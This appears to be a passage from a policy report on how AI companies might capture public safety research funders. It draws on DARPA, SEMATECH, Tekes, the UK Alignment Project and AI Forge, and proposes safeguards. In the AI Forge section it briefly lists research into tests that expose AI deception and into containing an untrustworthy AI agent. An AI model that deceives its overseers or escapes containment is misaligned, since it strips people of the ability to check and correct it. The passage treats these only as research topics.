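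Dugan replied that she had asked for ethics advice, followed it exactly and never explicitly endorsed the company. She had left DARPA by the time the investigation ended, so the investigators recommended no action. Google, her next employer, also denied that she had endorsed anything, according to Military Times (2014). In Government Executive's *Former DARPA Chief Broke Ethics Rules, Watchdog Finds* (2014), POGO said the case showed that the government needed stronger conflict-of-interest laws.

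One director's breach does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, since nobody showed that DARPA's policy had repeatedly shifted towards the company's interests. But it shows a gap in ordinary recusal, because Dugan stayed out of contract decisions while promoting the theory behind the company's products. Similarly, a programme manager who had founded an interpretability company could avoid every vote on its grants and still persuade colleagues to spend most of the safety budget on interpretability.

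### SEMATECH: an industry-led programme

American chipmakers lost much of their market to Japan in the 1980s. In 1987, 14 of them formed SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve manufacturing. Congress agreed to pay about half of its costs through the Defense Department, which put DARPA in charge of oversight.

Companies helped make the case for this money. A report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, had recommended spending $200m a year on such an institute, and Congress provided $100m a year. Several members of the panel behind the report came from companies that joined SEMATECH. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), an attack on the programme in a libertarian magazine, treats their involvement as a sign that the industry was arguing for its own interests.

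Congress also chose to let the companies lead. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the research, and about 60% of SEMATECH's technical staff were on loan from member companies. GAO's *SEMATECH's Start-up Activities* describes an advisory council of seven business leaders and five officials. DARPA still had some leverage at the start. Before providing money in 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to write a detailed plan and to spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research.

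GAO concluded that SEMATECH had improved the industry's technology while protecting the government's interest, and that company leadership was one reason it worked. In 1989, for example, an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, so SEMATECH moved money to those suppliers. Officials would have struggled to discover the problem without seeing the companies' buying plans.

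Smaller companies gained much less. Membership cost at least $1m a year, and most of the ten non-members GAO interviewed said they could not afford it. They reported slight benefits at most, although half of them thought SEMATECH was helping the industry as a whole at least moderately.

T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chipmaker outside the consortium, makes a more damaging accusation in *Semiconductor Subsidies?* (2025). He writes that SEMATECH helped pay for new manufacturing equipment on condition that suppliers kept it from non-members for a year. He says SEMATECH denied this but that he later obtained a signed contract. Rodgers had campaigned against the consortium from the beginning, so his account needs some caution. If it is accurate, large companies used public money to hold back smaller American competitors, which would be hard to defend as part of Congress's purpose.

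Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will usually prefer help that keeps newcomers out to a cash subsidy, which attracts new companies that want a share. The leading AI companies have little need for a few million pounds in grants, but they could gain much more from a testing standard that they already meet and smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

If Congress's stated aims define the public interest, the rest of SEMATECH was probably not capture, because Congress set out to help the chip industry and gave it control. But this shows a weakness in Carpenter's suggestion. Companies can influence a law before it passes and then cite it as proof that the agency serves the public.

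SEMATECH would be a poor model for funding safety research with no commercial return even if its member companies had behaved perfectly. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) describes a study by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who found that joining led members to spend slightly less on their own research. They concluded that SEMATECH had mainly saved companies from duplicating one another's work, rather than paying for research they would otherwise have neglected. The effect was only marginally significant, but it is what one would expect when companies choose the projects.

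### Tekes, Nokia and the cost of success

Tekes supported research at Nokia as the company grew into the world's largest maker of mobile phones. It also funded other large Finnish companies. Tekes existed to make Finnish industry more competitive, so the grants alone are not evidence that these companies had captured the agency.

In *The Revolutionary Power of Peripheral Agencies* (2013), a comparison of Finland and Israel, the political scientists Dan Breznitz and Darius Ornston argue that small agencies on the margins of government can try new policies partly because powerful people pay them little attention. In their account, if the policies succeed, the agency's budget and reputation grow, and established interests start to care what it does. The agency then finds it harder to experiment or to abandon the companies and industries it helped to build.

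Business Finland's recent spending fits this account without proving it. Most of the €257m from its digital programmes went to large companies, and its "leading company" competitions give a large firm the central role. But large companies also do a lot of research, and a ministry that wants growth has good reasons to fund them. Showing capture would require evidence that these companies had pushed the agency away from better uses of the money.

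The argument matters for safety funders because they are still small. A company with billions in revenue has little reason to lobby a £27m research fund. That would change if auditors or regulators began to rely on tests the fund had paid for, since a test could then delay a company by months. A funder should therefore set its rules on company influence early, when companies have less reason to resist them.

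### Company money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI gave £5.6m of the Alignment Project's £27m, or about 21%. That would pay for 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant of about £450,000. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as supporters but gives no figures, so AI companies' combined share is probably higher.

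The timing supports OpenAI's claim that its money does not influence which projects AISI selects. OpenAI had little chance to shape this competition because it joined in February 2026, months after AISI had chosen the topics and criteria, received the proposals and passed its planned date for decisions.

AISI lists Anthropic and Amazon among the backers at the launch in July 2025, so they could have commented on the topics before applicants saw them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they did. The range of winners is also evidence against company control, because a company trying to steer the fund towards its own products would be unlikely to choose economists studying incentives or a non-profit building an alternative to today's AI agents.

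OpenAI's influence could be greater in a later round. If AISI came to expect a fifth of its money from one company, its officials would know how many projects they might lose by offending it, even if nobody at the company mentioned a particular grant. AISI also needs access to OpenAI's models to test them, so it would depend on a company it tests for both access and money.

The government says an advisory board leads the project. Its members include Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another member is Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero won one of the grants. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so the advisory board may have had no say over individual grants. But neither announcement describes Bengio's role or says whether he stepped aside when AISI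 considered LawZero.

LawZero may well have deserved its grant, and a board without leading researchers would give poor advice. But a safety funder can serve the researchers it pays, not only the companies it hopes to influence. Stigler included universities among the groups that are good at obtaining public money. Alignment researchers also favour particular methods and organisations, and a £1m grant matters more to them than to OpenAI.

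### How AI companies helped to write AI Forge's agenda

AI companies had a more direct role in AI Forge. DARPA says the eight companies at its January 2026 workshop reached "consensus" with officials on the first list of challenges. The White House had already chosen the three broad areas, so the companies helped decide what researchers would do within them.

The list does not seem to avoid awkward subjects. It covers tests that can expose deception, ways to contain an AI agent that is assumed to be untrustworthy, and ways for outsiders to trace the cause of a failure without seeing inside the model. The last of these could help customers hold a developer responsible.

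A more likely problem is that companies used the workshop to pass some of their costs to taxpayers. DARPA justifies the programme by saying industry neglects these challenges, but the companies at the workshop had an interest in naming problems they wanted the government to pay to solve. DARPA could check by asking each company, in confidence, what it already spends on each challenge and whether it would stop if the government started funding the work. Without those answers, DARPA's claim of neglect is based partly on statements from companies that benefit from the programme.

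Companies may also see what universities told DARPA about themselves. In its request for information, DARPA said it would share the responses with outside advisers, including representatives of frontier AI companies once they joined the programme's forum. Universities had to name key researchers, describe their computing facilities and rank the three areas by interest. The names may have helped companies recruit. The responses should not have given companies unpublished ideas, because they were not research proposals and DARPA told universities to leave out confidential material.

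It is less clear how much power companies will have over the projects. DARPA says a forum of industry, universities and government will "identify, fund, and manage" the research, but in the programme manager's slides, companies only advise and provide models. A company that can vote on a project has far more influence than one that answers technical questions, so DARPA should publish who votes.

DARPA also tells companies that joining the forum will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Their knowledge could improve this infrastructure. But if government buyers later required it, these companies would have helped write a test that their competitors had to pass. Competitors outside the forum should be able to comment on a method before any agency requires it.

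The companies helped set AI Forge's agenda at DARPA's invitation. That alone does not show that the agenda moved away from the public interest. No awards are known yet, so nobody can compare what the programme funds with what it turns down.

### Why safety funders still work with companies

A funder that avoided companies altogether would protect its independence but weaken its research. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, which few outsiders can study without the developer's help. Engineers at these companies also know which problems they have tried and failed to solve, and whether a proposed monitor would be too slow for a product with millions of users.

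Involving companies also makes them more likely to adopt the results, because a company that has helped to define a problem has less excuse to ignore the answer. GAO credited much of SEMATECH's progress to the active involvement of senior executives, which supports this argument. But those executives wanted better manufacturing, and they might have been less enthusiastic about a programme whose findings could give them reason to delay a product.

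Public funders depend on industry most obviously for computing power. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 11 companies promised $2.4bn in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a US programme that uses AI for scientific research. Nvidia promised $1bn and OpenAI $200m. By comparison, one of the programme's main calls for research proposals offered $293m of government money and required large teams to include a private-sector partner.

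These gifts may allow research that the government could not otherwise afford, though a credit usually costs the company less than its stated value. The donor has no reason to fear the results of most of the Genesis Mission's science. A safety researcher using OpenAI credits to test an OpenAI model would be in a much weaker position, because the company could end the work by not renewing the credits.

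### Projects that never went ahead

Company influence would be easiest to see in projects that a funder refused or altered. AISI turned down more than 740 proposals for the Alignment Project and published a list of only the winners. It also helped the 101 shortlisted teams revise their plans. AISI's announcements mention no project that a company blocked or changed, but a public body would be unlikely to announce one. Some researchers may also have avoided sensitive topics without anyone asking them to.

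AISI could let independent researchers examine the rejected proposals in confidence. The researchers might ask experts who did not know which proposals had won to mark those that could have produced findings AI companies would dislike. AISI funded 59% of its shortlist, so if the experts marked 20 of the 101 proposals, about 12 of those should have won. If only six had, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers would then need to check whether the losing proposals were weaker, and search letters and meeting notes for signs that a company had intervened.

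A project can change in an industry's favour without any pressure from that industry. Companies may profit from ARIA's decision to move Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity, but ARIA published other reasons for the change. Unless evidence emerges that companies lobbied for it, the change is better described as a debatable research decision than as industry capture.

### Safeguards

Pooling donations is a cheap way to limit donors' influence. Companies would pay into a common fund, and none could choose projects or withdraw money from a project it disliked. Their contributions should cover several years, so that officials do not have to ask for more soon after publishing an unwelcome result. The government could also limit each company's share, perhaps to 10%, although for the Alignment Project this would have meant finding about £3m elsewhere.

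It may also matter whether public money comes before company money. A proposal published by the Institute for Progress would have the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research centre created under the CHIPS Act of 2022, use public money to build shared facilities in the first five years and rely more on company fees afterwards. The centre would then have facilities that companies wanted before it needed their money. A safety funder could do the same with a secure testing laboratory.

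Recusal should cover the choice of research topics as well as individual grants. A programme manager with shares in a company could still explain its technology to colleagues, but someone else should decide how much of the budget that technology receives. Outsiders can't check this unless the agency publishes its staff's interests and gives reasons for its main decisions. The agency should also record what companies asked for at workshops and which of their suggestions it accepted. Some security research will need a confidential version of these records, which an independent auditor could read.

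Rules on later employment are harder to design. US law bars officials involved in contracts of $10m or more from working for the contractor for a year, with some exceptions. It also bars them for life from lobbying the government over a specific matter they handled personally. These rules would miss most of the risk in safety funding. The Alignment Project's largest grants, at about £1m, are below that threshold, and the contractor rule does not cover the AI companies with the strongest interest in the project's decisions, because they are donors and users of the research.

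A wider ban could stop a manager from joining any frontier AI company for a year after leaving. But people accept short posts at ARPA-style agencies partly because they can return to industry afterwards, and few would join if it meant a year without work. The agency could pay their salary during that year. This would add a third to the salary cost of a manager on a three-year contract, a small sum compared with a programme budget of tens of millions of pounds.

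A funder can protect the research by buying independent computing power, either on a public supercomputer or from a cloud company that does not make the model under test. Researchers can then run openly available models without asking permission. They still won't have access to a company's newest private model, so the funder needs a written agreement with the company before the project starts. The agreement should state which model researchers can use and for how long, and bar the company from ending access because of what they find.

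The agreement must also protect the right to publish. A company can fairly ask for a delay if a paper would reveal a weakness that attackers could use immediately. The funder could allow 90 days to fix it and let an independent security expert remove dangerous details. After that, the researchers should be free to publish, even if the company disagrees. AI Forge's open-source licences let others reuse results but do not by themselves stop a company from restricting what researchers may say about its model. For evaluation, the right to publish is probably more important than any rule about donors, because a test that finds a dangerous ability is of little use if only the model's developer learns the result.
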